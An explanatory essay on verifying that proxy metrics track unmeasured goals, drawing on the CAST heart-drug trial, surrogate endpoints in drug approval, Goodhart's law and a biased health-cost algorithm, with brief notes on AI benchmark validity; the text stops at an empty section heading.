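# Verifying that a proxy metric tracks the unmeasured goal it stands for

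## What it means for a proxy to track a goal

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure and act on in place of something they want but cannot measure, or cannot measure soon enough. Doctors lower blood pressure to prevent strokes. Schools try to raise test scores because they want pupils to understand the subject. Software managers watch this week's clicks because they want customers who will still be there in a year. AI developers train models to produce highly rated answers in the hope that those answers are useful. They all assume that improving the measured quantity also improves the outcome they want. This assumption is a factual claim that can be false even when nearly everyone in a field finds it obvious.

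### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Extra heartbeats, out of step with the heart's regular rhythm, are common after a heart attack, and to cardiologists in the 1980s they looked like a very good proxy for the risk of death. Survivors who had many of them died more often. In the cohort behind *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, the 26 percent of patients who had ten or more extra beats an hour were 2.6 times as likely to die within a year as the rest. The link remained after the researchers allowed for other risk factors, such as a weakly pumping heart. They also estimated that drugs could control about 90 percent of these arrhythmias.

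Mike Lauer of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) describes the doctors' reasoning in *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Extra heartbeats were associated with sudden death and the new drugs suppressed these beats, so doctors expected the drugs to prevent sudden death. Fleming and DeMets's *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) reports that more than 200,000 people a year in the United States came to take the three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine), although no trial had tested whether they lowered the death rate.

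Some experts had doubts at the time. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells Bennett Holman's reconstruction, in which drug companies and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a conference to settle what evidence the drugs would need for approval. The panel chose suppression of extra beats as the measure instead of deaths, and the FDA accepted this, though several of its own members acknowledged that suppression could not guarantee a benefit to patients. Leefmann does not check Holman's account independently. If it is right, the companies' money helped produce the apparent consensus.

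The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began with a pilot study in 1982. The pilot compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients to see whether any could safely suppress extra heartbeats, according to the project description, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The three drugs that went on to the main trial suppressed extra beats better than the placebo. But the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) reports that extra beats also fell significantly in patients on the placebo, and that 19 percent of those patients had a serious event within a year that could have been mistaken for a drug's side effect. Without a comparison group, a doctor would have overestimated both the benefit and the harm of the drugs.

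The main trial, CAST, was an unusually favourable test of the proxy because it compared only patients in whom treatment had already succeeded by that measure. Doctors first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. One of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75 percent), and the investigators then randomly assigned those patients to stay on the drug or take a placebo.

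The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) states that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, in NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), or about one additional death for every 21 people treated. Later results showed more deaths on moricizine too.

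CAST nearly did not happen. Lauer recalls that many doctors thought a placebo group would be unethical because it seemed obvious to them that the drugs worked.

### Three claims that people confuse

When people say that a proxy "tracks" a goal, they may mean any of three things:

- *Correlation across cases:* people, schools or products that do better on the proxy also tend to do better on the goal.
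- *Effect prediction:* an intervention that moves the proxy moves the goal in the corresponding direction.
- *Stability under optimisation:* the relation between proxy and goal holds while someone searches for whatever scores best on the proxy and keeps pushing.

Cardiologists had good evidence that extra heartbeats correlated with death, and acted as if they had evidence that a drug's effect on extra beats would predict its effect on deaths. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose half of all heart attack survivors have badly damaged hearts and half have lightly damaged ones. Among the badly damaged, 80 percent have frequent extra beats and 12 percent die within a year. Among the lightly damaged, 20 percent have frequent extra beats and 3 percent die. Suppose also that the extra beats themselves are harmless. Then 10.2 percent of patients with frequent extra beats die, against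 4.8 percent of the others, so extra beats are a strong predictor of death. But a drug that only removes the extra beats leaves the overall death rate at 7.5 percent. If the drug also has a toxic effect that kills 4 percent of those who take it, the death rate rises to about 11.5 percent, even though heart monitors show that the extra beats are gone.

The cardiologists did adjust for damage to the heart, but adjustment removes the influence of that damage only as far as the other measurements capture it. Nor can adjusting data on untreated patients reveal whether a new drug will affect them in ways that bypass the disease process. Fleming and DeMets think such effects are the most important reason why these proxies fail. They offer this as a likely explanation for CAST, but say that they are speculating.

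Other proxies have failed in the same way. Drugs that raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol that doctors traditionally associated with healthier hearts, did not reliably reduce heart attacks and other cardiovascular events (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025, *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*). The diabetes drug rosiglitazone lowered blood glucose as intended, but later came off the European market because it increased cardiovascular events (Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani, 2017, *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*).

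Measuring a proxy can even hide harm to the goal. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a small trial of lorcainide, another drug against irregular heartbeats. At week six, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients with usable recordings had severe arrhythmias, against 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators called the drug effective. By then, 9 of the 48 patients assigned to lorcainide had died, against 1 of the 47 assigned to placebo. The arrhythmia comparison left out the patients who had died because they had no heartbeat to record.

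A proxy can predict an intervention's effect on the goal without being stable under optimisation. Blood pressure, for example, is one of the better proxies in medicine. In trials, low-dose diuretics lowered it and also reduced strokes and deaths, and Fleming and DeMets accept it as reliable for judging those drugs. They would not rely on it for a new class of drug, which might lower blood pressure equally well but do harm by another mechanism. Ranking a hundred candidate drugs by how far they lower blood pressure runs this risk, because the search will turn up drugs that work in ways the old trials never covered.

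Optimisation can break the relation with a single drug as well. In another invented case, each unit of reduction in blood pressure prevents 2 deaths per thousand patients, while side effects cause 0.05 deaths per thousand multiplied by the square of the reduction. Trials at reductions of 5, 10 and 15 units would find net savings of 8.75, 15 and 18.75 lives per thousand. Within this range, the effect on the proxy correctly predicts the effect on the goal. But the net benefit peaks at a reduction of 20 units and falls to zero at 40. A doctor told to lower pressure as far as possible, who reaches a reduction of 50 units, causes 25 additional deaths per thousand. Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

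What a proxy must do depends on the decision it is used for. A cardiologist choosing which patients to watch closely needs only correlation, and extra heartbeats did help predict who was at risk. To prescribe a drug because it suppresses extra beats, the cardiologist needs effect prediction, meaning that the drug's effect on the beats predicts its effect on the risk. Anyone who plans to tune, reward or select on a number for years needs stability under optimisation, meaning that the number keeps tracking the goal while people try to improve it. There is usually the least evidence for this last property.

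### Terms

The *goal* is the outcome or property that the people running a system want, whether or not anyone measures it. In CAST the goal was survival. Stating the goal is useful even when it seems obvious, because people can want more than one thing. Fleming and DeMets describe milrinone, a heart failure drug that let patients exercise more but raised the death rate from 23 to 29 percent. Exercise tolerance is part of the goal for a patient who wants to climb the stairs, but it is a bad proxy for a regulator who treats it as a sign of longer life.

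A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal. It is a *declared proxy* if they say openly what goal it stands for. Declaring the goal doesn't show that the proxy works, and people often do so without offering evidence that it does. Heneghan and colleagues cite an analysis of 626 randomised trials in which researchers used a declared proxy as the main outcome in 17 percent. They discussed whether the proxy was valid in only a third of those, leaving roughly 70 trials with no such discussion.

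A *substitution claim* is the statement that acting on the proxy serves the goal, for given decisions, people and conditions. The qualifiers matter. The FDA had approved the three drugs for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, but the patients in CAST had few symptoms or none. Leefmann notes that even Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who promoted the theory that extra beats set off sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors later erred in the other direction by applying the trial's result for heart attack survivors to quite different heart conditions without direct data.

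The claim should also name the intervention. Fleming and DeMets report a meta-analysis of 50 trials that lowered cholesterol by diet, hormones and various drugs. Cholesterol fell by 10 percent on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent and overall mortality rose by 1 percent. In a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin, a newer drug, lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and overall mortality by 30 percent. Neither result can settle whether lowering cholesterol saves lives, because that claim doesn't specify how cholesterol is lowered.

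A *criterion* is a direct or better-accepted measure of the goal that people use to check the proxy. Criteria vary in quality. CAST counted deaths from arrhythmia and deaths from any cause. Death from any cause is the stronger criterion because nobody has to judge why a patient died.

### Late goals and goals with no direct measure

Some goals can be measured, but measuring them is slow or expensive. Examples are survival and whether a customer still has an account after a year. People use proxies for these goals to save time and money. Fleming and DeMets discuss a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer, which could have needed more than 50,000 men if the investigators had counted symptomatic disease or deaths. Counting positive biopsies instead cut the number to about a third.

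A proxy for a late goal can be checked against the goal itself. Someone can change the proxy in one randomly chosen group, leave another group alone, and later measure the goal in both. They may only be able to afford this occasionally, so the practical problem is how many decisions based on the proxy a few expensive comparisons can support. But such a comparison can give a clear answer, as CAST did.

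Some goals, such as well-being and understanding, cannot be measured directly, even later. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands algebra can set an exam, ask her to explain a proof aloud, or give her an unfamiliar problem, but each result also reflects something else, such as memory, fluency or nerves. An investigator can collect several imperfect measures with different weaknesses and check whether they agree and differ where they should. Psychologists call the resulting case for reading a score as a measure of such a property *construct validity*. The case builds up by degrees, and it can still be wrong if all the measures share an error.

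People confuse goals that have no direct measure with goals that can be measured directly but only later, and they do so in both directions. A company that adopts one questionnaire, names it the well-being score and checks other metrics against it is treating the first kind of goal as the second. The doctors who opposed CAST made the opposite mistake. Their goal was to prevent deaths, which can be counted, but they argued against a trial that would count them.

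### The order of work

The steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive, and a failure at an early one can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. State the claim. Write down the proxy, the goal, the intervention, the people and the conditions, and say whether the decision needs correlation, effect prediction or stability under optimisation.
2. Identify the kind of failure to fear. A proxy that never tracked its goal and a proxy that optimisation has spoiled can look alike from outside, and they call for different evidence and different repairs.
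3. Look for circular evidence, meaning evidence that depends on the proxy itself or shares its errors. A second heart monitor would have confirmed that the extra beats had gone and told cardiologists nothing about deaths. This step mostly takes reading, and it can dispose of a thick file of apparent support.
4. Test the proxy against the goal. For late goals this means experiments that record both, and medicine has formal tests of surrogate endpoints for the purpose. Where no direct measure exists, it means the slower comparison of several criteria.
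5. Test the whole chain if the proxy stands for something that is itself a proxy. In the 50 cholesterol trials the link from cholesterol to coronary deaths held up, and the benefit still failed to reach overall survival.
6. Test under optimisation: push the proxy as hard as the real system will push it, and measure the goal while doing so. This comes last because it costs the most, and because there is little point in stress-testing a relation that does not hold under ordinary conditions.

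## How to state the claim and grade the evidence already there

A streaming service might justify ranking its shows by watch time by claiming that people who watch more stay longer. That claim is hard to refute because it doesn't specify whose watch time, over what period, how much longer, or what the service plans to do about it. Medicine has stricter requirements for a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers use in a trial in place of how patients feel, function or survive. According to *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research*, anyone who proposes one must specify the clinical outcome, the class of intervention and the population. A testable claim needs a few more details, given here for an invented service.

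| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal in words | A new subscriber is still paying a year after joining |
| Proxy and formula | Minutes of video played in the first seven days, up to 360 a day, not counting episodes that autoplay started; average over everyone in the group, with zero for people who never watched |
| Decisions | Whether to launch changes to the ranking of recommended shows (not prices, notifications or autoplay) |
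| Population | Adults joining on the standard monthly plan |
| Time horizon | Proxy at day 7, goal at day 365 |
| Direction and size | Every 10 minutes that a ranking change adds to the average raises one-year retention by 0.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 60 percent |
| Refuting result | A ranking change adds 20 minutes, which predicts a gain of 1 point, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the actual gain lies wholly below 0.5 points |

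The formula leaves a lot of room for choice. Flake and Fried (2020) point out in *Measurement Schmeasurement* that a researcher can add up a ten-item questionnaire in 1,023 different ways by choosing which items to include. Watch time can also be calculated in different ways. A service that averages only over people who opened the app will drop the subscribers it has driven away, much as the lorcainide investigators dropped the patients who had died.

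The population and the decision matter because a proxy can be acceptable for one use and not for another. HbA1c, for example, measures average blood glucose over recent months. Canada's Common Drug Review, which advised public drug plans on what to pay for, never questioned HbA1c as an outcome for insulin in type 1 diabetes. It declined to accept HbA1c for two of three oral drugs for type 2 diabetes, as *Surrogate outcomes* reports.

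People most often leave out the refuting result, and it is easy to write one that could never occur. With 150,000 subscribers in each group, the confidence interval in the example extends about 0.35 points either side of the estimate, so an observed gain below about 0.15 points refutes the claim. If the new ranking has no effect on retention, the experiment has roughly an 80 percent chance of refuting the claim. With 10,000 in each group, the interval extends almost 1.4 points either side, so retention would have to fall by nearly a full point to refute the claim.

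### Kane's argument-based validation

Even a fully specified claim contains several assumptions. In a 1990 essay, Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, proposed a way to separate them. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes its two steps. The tester first writes down how people will interpret and use the scores, including every inference between the observed score and the final decision. The tester then looks for evidence for and against each inference.

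Kane developed the method for tests such as medical exams, which usually involve four inferences. An examiner watches a trainee interview a patient and gives a mark, assuming that the mark reflects what the trainee did (*scoring*). The examiners combine several marks and assume that the total reflects how the trainee performs in test conditions generally (*generalisation*). They also assume that performance in the test reflects performance with real patients (*extrapolation*), and that the result justifies a decision such as awarding a licence (*implications*). *Validation of educational assessments* stresses that any of these assumptions may be unjustified.

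For watch time, scoring is the step from what the player logs to what a person watched, and it fails if the subscriber was asleep. Generalisation is the step from one week's viewing to that person's usual viewing, which is doubtful for someone who joined over Christmas to finish one series. Extrapolation is the step from usual viewing to still paying a year later. The last inference, that the service should launch whichever ranking produces more viewing, is a claim about the effect of an intervention, and it can be false even if the other three hold. Heavy viewers may stay because they like the shows, and a ranking that gets everyone to watch for another 20 minutes may not make them any happier with the service.

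Writing out the inferences helps show where evidence is missing. Engineers can easily check the player's logs and confirm that the average is stable from week to week, so a validation file tends to contain mostly that kind of evidence, which doesn't test the last two inferences. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, notes that a benchmark can likewise produce the same score every time while systematically missing part of the ability it is supposed to measure.

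The method also shows when old evidence doesn't apply to a new use. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives the example of an exam for medical students. Evidence that it identifies who should pass a paediatrics placement would not justify using it to license paediatricians. *The interpretation-use argument* cites the criticism that Kane's approach is too flexible to be practical, and his four headings indeed don't specify how much evidence is enough.

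### Levels of evidence for a surrogate endpoint

Medical researchers have scales for grading the evidence behind a surrogate. Schuster Bruce, Brhlikova and colleagues (2019), in *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints*, compare two of them, one by Oriana Ciani and colleagues and one by John Powers and Thomas Fleming, who also worked on the 1996 paper on surrogates. The numbering is easy to misread, because Fleming and Powers reserve level 1 for the clinical outcome itself.

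| Evidence | Ciani | Fleming and Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials show that treatment effects on the surrogate correspond to treatment effects on the outcome | Level 1 | Level 2: validated surrogate |
| Observational studies show a consistent association between surrogate and outcome | Level 2 | Level 3: "reasonably likely" to predict benefit |
| Knowledge of the disease makes a link plausible | Level 3 | Level 4: a correlate of biological activity |

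The rows match only roughly, because a surrogate can count as "reasonably likely" for Fleming and Powers when its evidence reaches only the plausibility level on Ciani's scale. Fleming and Powers also tie their two middle levels to a specific disease and class of drugs, and want evidence that the risk of harm outside the intended mechanism is acceptable.

Before CAST, the evidence on extra heartbeats reached only the middle row. Non-fatal heart attacks also fall short of the top row as a surrogate for death in trials of treatments for coronary artery disease, even though they seem very plausible. In *Assessment of Nonfatal Myocardial Infarction as a Surrogate*, O'Fee, Deych and colleagues (2021) pooled 144 randomised trials with 1.2 million patients and found that a treatment's effect on non-fatal heart attacks was not a valid substitute for its effect on mortality.

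How closely the effects must correspond is a matter of convention. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses drugs, uses the correlation between the two effects across trials. It calls a surrogate proven if the entire 95 percent confidence interval is at or above 0.85, and disproven if it is entirely at or below 0.7. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, call these cut-offs arbitrary but useful. They add that a correlation of 0.7 is weaker than it sounds, because variation in the surrogate then accounts for only 49 percent of the variation in survival.

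Neither scale has a level for whether a proxy keeps tracking its goal when people optimise for it. A surrogate in the top row has passed the test of predicting the effects of treatments already tried.

### How often the evidence exists

Schuster Bruce and colleagues applied both scales to 51 products that the European Medicines Agency approved through two fast routes between 2011 and 2018. Surrogates were the basis for 46 of the approvals, and the researchers found no study that validated any of them for the use in question. They acknowledge that they may have missed some, and their main search went back only ten years. Evidence is also likely to be thinnest for products approved through fast routes.

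The US FDA publishes a table of surrogate markers that companies may use as the main measure in trials. In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), Joshua Wallach of Emory University and colleagues examined 37 of these markers, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. They searched for meta-analyses of clinical trials that compared effects on the marker with effects on a clinical outcome, and found none for 22 of the markers. The other 15 had 54 meta-analyses between them, covering 109 pairings of a marker with an outcome. Researchers had reported a correlation for 59 of those pairings, but only 10 pairings had one that reached 0.85, the threshold for high strength.

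Craven (2024) reports in *Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses linking them to outcomes* that 17 of the markers without a meta-analysis were for traditional approval, the ordinary route. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, FDA officials had said that surrogates on this route usually rest on such meta-analyses at a minimum. A missing meta-analysis doesn't show that a marker is bad, and the FDA may hold unpublished data. The federation complains, however, that companies treat a marker's place in the FDA's table as a sign that it is "accepted", whatever the evidence behind it.

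The evidence is no better for cancer drugs. Kemp and Prasad report that of the 55 approvals the FDA based on surrogates between 2009 and 2014, 36 had no study comparing treatment effects across trials, and only 3 used a surrogate that correlated highly with survival. The agency has also moved surrogates freely from one disease to another. About a third of its roughly 194 uses of a surrogate for cancer drugs between 1992 and 2019 were the first use of that surrogate in that type of cancer, according to *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*.

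All of these surveys require evidence of validity. Most of the surrogate-based trials in the review that Heneghan and colleagues cite did not even discuss validity.

Evidence of validity is often missing in psychology too. Flake and Fried cite a survey of seven journals on educational behaviour in which 40 to 93 percent of measures, depending on the journal, lacked any validity evidence. They also cite work suggesting that the problem goes beyond poor reporting. When researchers tested common measures on new data, those with less published validity evidence were less likely to do well.

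Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest survey for AI, *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed these down with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its makers usually intend the score to stand for something broader, such as reasoning or harmlessness. About 78 percent of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

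Just over half of the papers (53.4 percent) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did. That figure looks better than the medical ones mainly because the standard was lower. The reviewers counted the use of real coding problems as evidence, or an argument that the design captured what users want, which would be plausibility on Ciani's scale. In 31.2 percent of the papers, the benchmark was compared with a more realistic setting, which is closer to a check against a criterion. These figures are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The survey stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, so it cannot show whether those are better or worse.

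A benchmark can be sound for a narrow claim and weak for a broad one. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, although models' scores drop on fresh questions of the same kind, probably because the models had seen some of the originals in training. They are less comfortable with treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

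### Acting before the evidence is in

It can be reasonable to act before top-level evidence is available, because patients with a fatal disease can die while investigators wait for survival data. In 1992, after pressure from patients, the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, estimate that patients get access to important drugs about three years earlier this way. Schuster Bruce and colleagues cite an estimate that surrogates save only 11 months in developing cancer drugs in the US.

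An invented example shows how much depends on the confirmatory trial. Suppose a new drug has a one in three chance of working. If it works, it saves 200 lives a year, and if it doesn't, its side effects kill 40 people a year. A proper trial takes three years. Approving the drug now instead of after the trial saves an expected 200 lives, because there is a one in three chance of saving 600. But there is also a two in three chance that the drug doesn't work, so each year that regulators take to remove an ineffective drug adds about 27 expected deaths. If they take 3.8 years, early approval saves about 99 lives on balance. If they take 7.3 years, it saves about 5, and if they take ten, it causes a net loss of about 67.

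Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, looked at 31 approvals that ended in withdrawal. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already under way at approval and 7.3 years when it was not. The gap is uncertain with so few cases, but drugs that won full approval showed the same pattern, taking 2.8 years with a trial under way and 5.6 without. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the trial be under way before accelerated approval. Kemp and Prasad had proposed a stricter rule, which would allow an unvalidated surrogate only for rare, dire conditions with few treatments, and only once the trial measuring survival or quality of life had recruited all its patients.

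Companies meet the condition in most cases, but often late. Tibau and colleagues' study of approval times covered 166 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had become full approvals, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* later found that 18 of 67 US cancer drugs were still awaiting confirmation after their deadlines had passed.

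A drug can receive full approval without being shown to improve the outcome patients care about most. Of the 102 confirmatory trials, 34 showed longer survival. Of the 35 that reported quality of life, 14 had favourable results, and some of these may be among those 34. More trials did well on a broader scale of clinical benefit, where 46 of 98 were rated high. Outside cancer, the FDA granted 50 accelerated approvals between 2013 and 2024, according to AJMC, a managed-care journal. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that 19 of these became full approvals, and that 10 of the 19 were again based on surrogate measures.

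The condition also doesn't cover many approvals based on surrogates. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) examined drugs that the FDA had singled out as promising and approved by the end of 2023. The FDA required a study to confirm the benefit for all 52 accelerated approvals, and companies had fulfilled 26 of those requirements by January 2024. But the FDA approved another 61 uses by the traditional route on surrogates alone, and it required a confirmatory study for only 4 of them.

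The streaming service can adopt the stricter version of this condition with little difficulty. It can use watch time as the evidence for launching the new ranking, as long as it first assigns 150,000 new subscribers to the old ranking for a year and names the person who will switch everyone back if retention does not rise.

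## How an unverified proxy differs from one that optimisation has spoiled

Suppose the streaming service launches its new ranking and watch time rises, but a year later subscriber retention has not improved. Extra viewing may never have made anyone stay, in which case the service needs a different metric. Or it may have helped at first, until engineers spent months tuning the ranking and it came to favour shows that people leave running in the background. In that case, an earlier version of the ranking may still work. Goodhart's law describes only this second problem, though people often use it to explain both.

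### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024), by John, Caldwell and colleagues, attributes the final wording of the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern's 1997 critique of auditing in higher education. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by Manheim and Garrabrant, defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

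All three wordings assume that the proxy and the goal were related before anyone optimised the proxy, because they describe a relationship collapsing or a measure ceasing to be good.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, which often occur together:

- *Regressional:* the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest. A pupil who wins a prize for the best mark in one exam will usually do a little worse in the next.
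- *Extremal:* optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship doesn't hold. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for, so its readings predict damage well on ordinary days and badly in a hurricane.
- *Causal:* acting on the proxy changes what connects it to the goal. A planner picks the windiest sites from old records, then builds so many windmills that they slow the wind.
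- *Adversarial:* other people, with aims of their own, exploit the proxy. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, who wanted fewer rats, offered residents one cent for each rat's tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some residents began to breed rats for the reward.

John and colleagues use the Hanoi rat bounty as an example of Goodhart's law, but the scheme had problems even before people started breeding rats. Officials first paid rat catchers for whole corpses. The number of corpses rose steeply, yet the rat population underground seemed unaffected. If the catchers were honest at that stage, the number of dead rats was already a poor guide to the number of live ones, and the scheme would have failed even without cheating.

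### What selection achieves with and without a relationship

A proxy is unverified when nobody has produced independent evidence of how well it tracks the goal. It may track the goal well, badly or not at all.

If the proxy and the goal together follow a normal distribution and someone selects the cases that score highest on the proxy, the average of those cases on the goal is their average on the proxy multiplied by the correlation between the two. Both averages are measured in standard deviations above the mean.

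| Cases selected | Average on the proxy | Average on the goal, correlation 0.7 | Average on the goal, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.23 | 0 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.87 | 0 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.36 | 0 |

When the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.7, the people selected score lower on the goal than on the proxy on average, and the gap grows from about 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations as selection gets stricter. This is regressional Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid it. But stricter selection still improves the goal, so this effect alone is no reason to give up a proxy. With a correlation of zero, the top 0.1 percent on the proxy are no better on the goal than people picked at random, and with a correlation of −0.3, the top 1 percent would be 0.8 standard deviations worse than average.

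It can be hard to tell these situations apart using only the selected cases. Within the top 1 percent, a correlation of 0.7 shrinks to about 0.29, because everyone there has similar proxy scores. An analyst with 30 such cases would get a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.59. A company that measures job performance only among the people it hired can therefore conclude that a useful entrance test is worthless. It needs results from people across the full range of scores, including some it would normally reject.

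### The health-cost algorithm

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had rare access to its inputs, its predictions and the patients' later outcomes.

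The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care from one year of their insurance claims. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, using data from 2013 to 2015.

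If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score would have been about equally sick. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. The researchers estimate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They trace the disparity to the choice to predict cost. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. On average across the whole sample, Black patients had 1.90 active chronic illnesses and cost $8,442 a year, while White patients had 1.20 and cost $7,540. That is about $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients, though the comparison is rough because illnesses vary in how much they cost to treat. Black patients also made fewer outpatient visits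 and nearly twice as many emergency visits.

*Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a slide presentation on the study, reports that the algorithm predicted costs accurately, so comparing predicted with actual costs would not have revealed a problem. Cost also looked like a reasonable proxy for health, because sicker people generally cost more. But it was wrong to assume that a Black patient and a White patient with equal costs have equal needs.

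The gap between spending and need was in the data before anyone trained an algorithm on it, so Goodhart's law doesn't explain this failure. Patients and doctors didn't have to game anything. The slides report that Black patients were in worse health at any given score, so a lower cut-off would have left the problem in place. Predicting cost more accurately would have reproduced the gap between spending and need more closely.

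A measure of health would have been a better target, and the researchers built one from the diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs in the hospital's own records. But even a perfect measure of illness would not test health systems' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that finding out who benefits is a harder, causal problem.

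### How to tell them apart

When a proxy has stopped delivering, or never started, three kinds of evidence help to identify the cause.

| | The proxy never tracked the goal | Optimisation spoiled the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Data from before the optimisation | No relationship between proxy and goal, or one that fails for the people or decisions in question | Proxy and goal moved together |
| Effect of relaxing the optimisation | The goal is as badly served as before | The relationship usually returns, at least in part |
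| Remedy that works | A different proxy, or direct measurement of the goal | Less pressure, limits on how far to push the proxy, checks for gaming |

Old data often cannot show whether optimisation spoiled a proxy or the proxy never tracked the goal, because nobody recorded the goal. Assuming that the proxy used to work is then a mistake. It is unverified, and someone has to measure the goal now to check it.

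Most organisations can experiment with relaxing the optimisation. The streaming service could give some new subscribers the ranking from before the months of tuning and see whether more of them stay. The test can mislead when people have adapted to the incentive, because removing it doesn't undo what they did in response. When Hanoi ended its rat bounty, breeders released their rats and the population surged.

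A proxy can also look spoiled when it isn't. John and colleagues discuss school grades, which can rise year after year without students learning more. If every school inflates its grades equally, a university can no longer compare this year's applicants with those of ten years ago, but it may still be able to rank this year's applicants against each other.

Mistaking one problem for the other wastes effort on the wrong remedy. A hospital that blamed gaming for the health-cost disparity would hire auditors to look for fraud and find nothing useful. A manager who blames the metric when the problem was excessive pressure will discard a measure that worked and put the same pressure on its replacement.

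John and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling a proxy that was poor from the start an *open* failure and one that optimisation made worse a *closed* failure. They note that the remedies can be opposite, because relying more heavily on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to aggravate a closed one. Relying on it more in an open failure helps only if the proxy correlates positively with the goal, so someone has to check that first. Even with a weak correlation of 0.3, selecting the top 1 percent on the proxy instead of the top 10 percent raises the average on the goal from 0.53 to 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation is zero, stricter selection achieves nothing, and if it is negative, stricter selection does harm.

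### Surrogation and value capture

Two related ideas concern how people think about a metric. Accounting researchers call it *surrogation* when managers forget that a measure stands for something else and treat it as the goal. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) summarises the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value capture*, in which a simplified metric replaces the richer values it was meant to serve. For example, someone who starts counting steps to get healthier may end up caring about the steps themselves.

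Neither idea is about whether the proxy tracks the goal. The doctors who prescribed the heart-rhythm drugs always knew they wanted to save lives, but the drugs still killed people. Someone who counts steps may have forgotten that the aim is health and still be getting healthier.

Both make verification less likely. A manager who thinks the satisfaction score is the same thing as customer satisfaction sees nothing to check. Value capture also makes verification harder, because people whose values have changed may sincerely report that the metric gives them what they want. Writing down the goal before the metric comes into use therefore helps, because people can still say what they want the metric for.

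### Objections to the distinction

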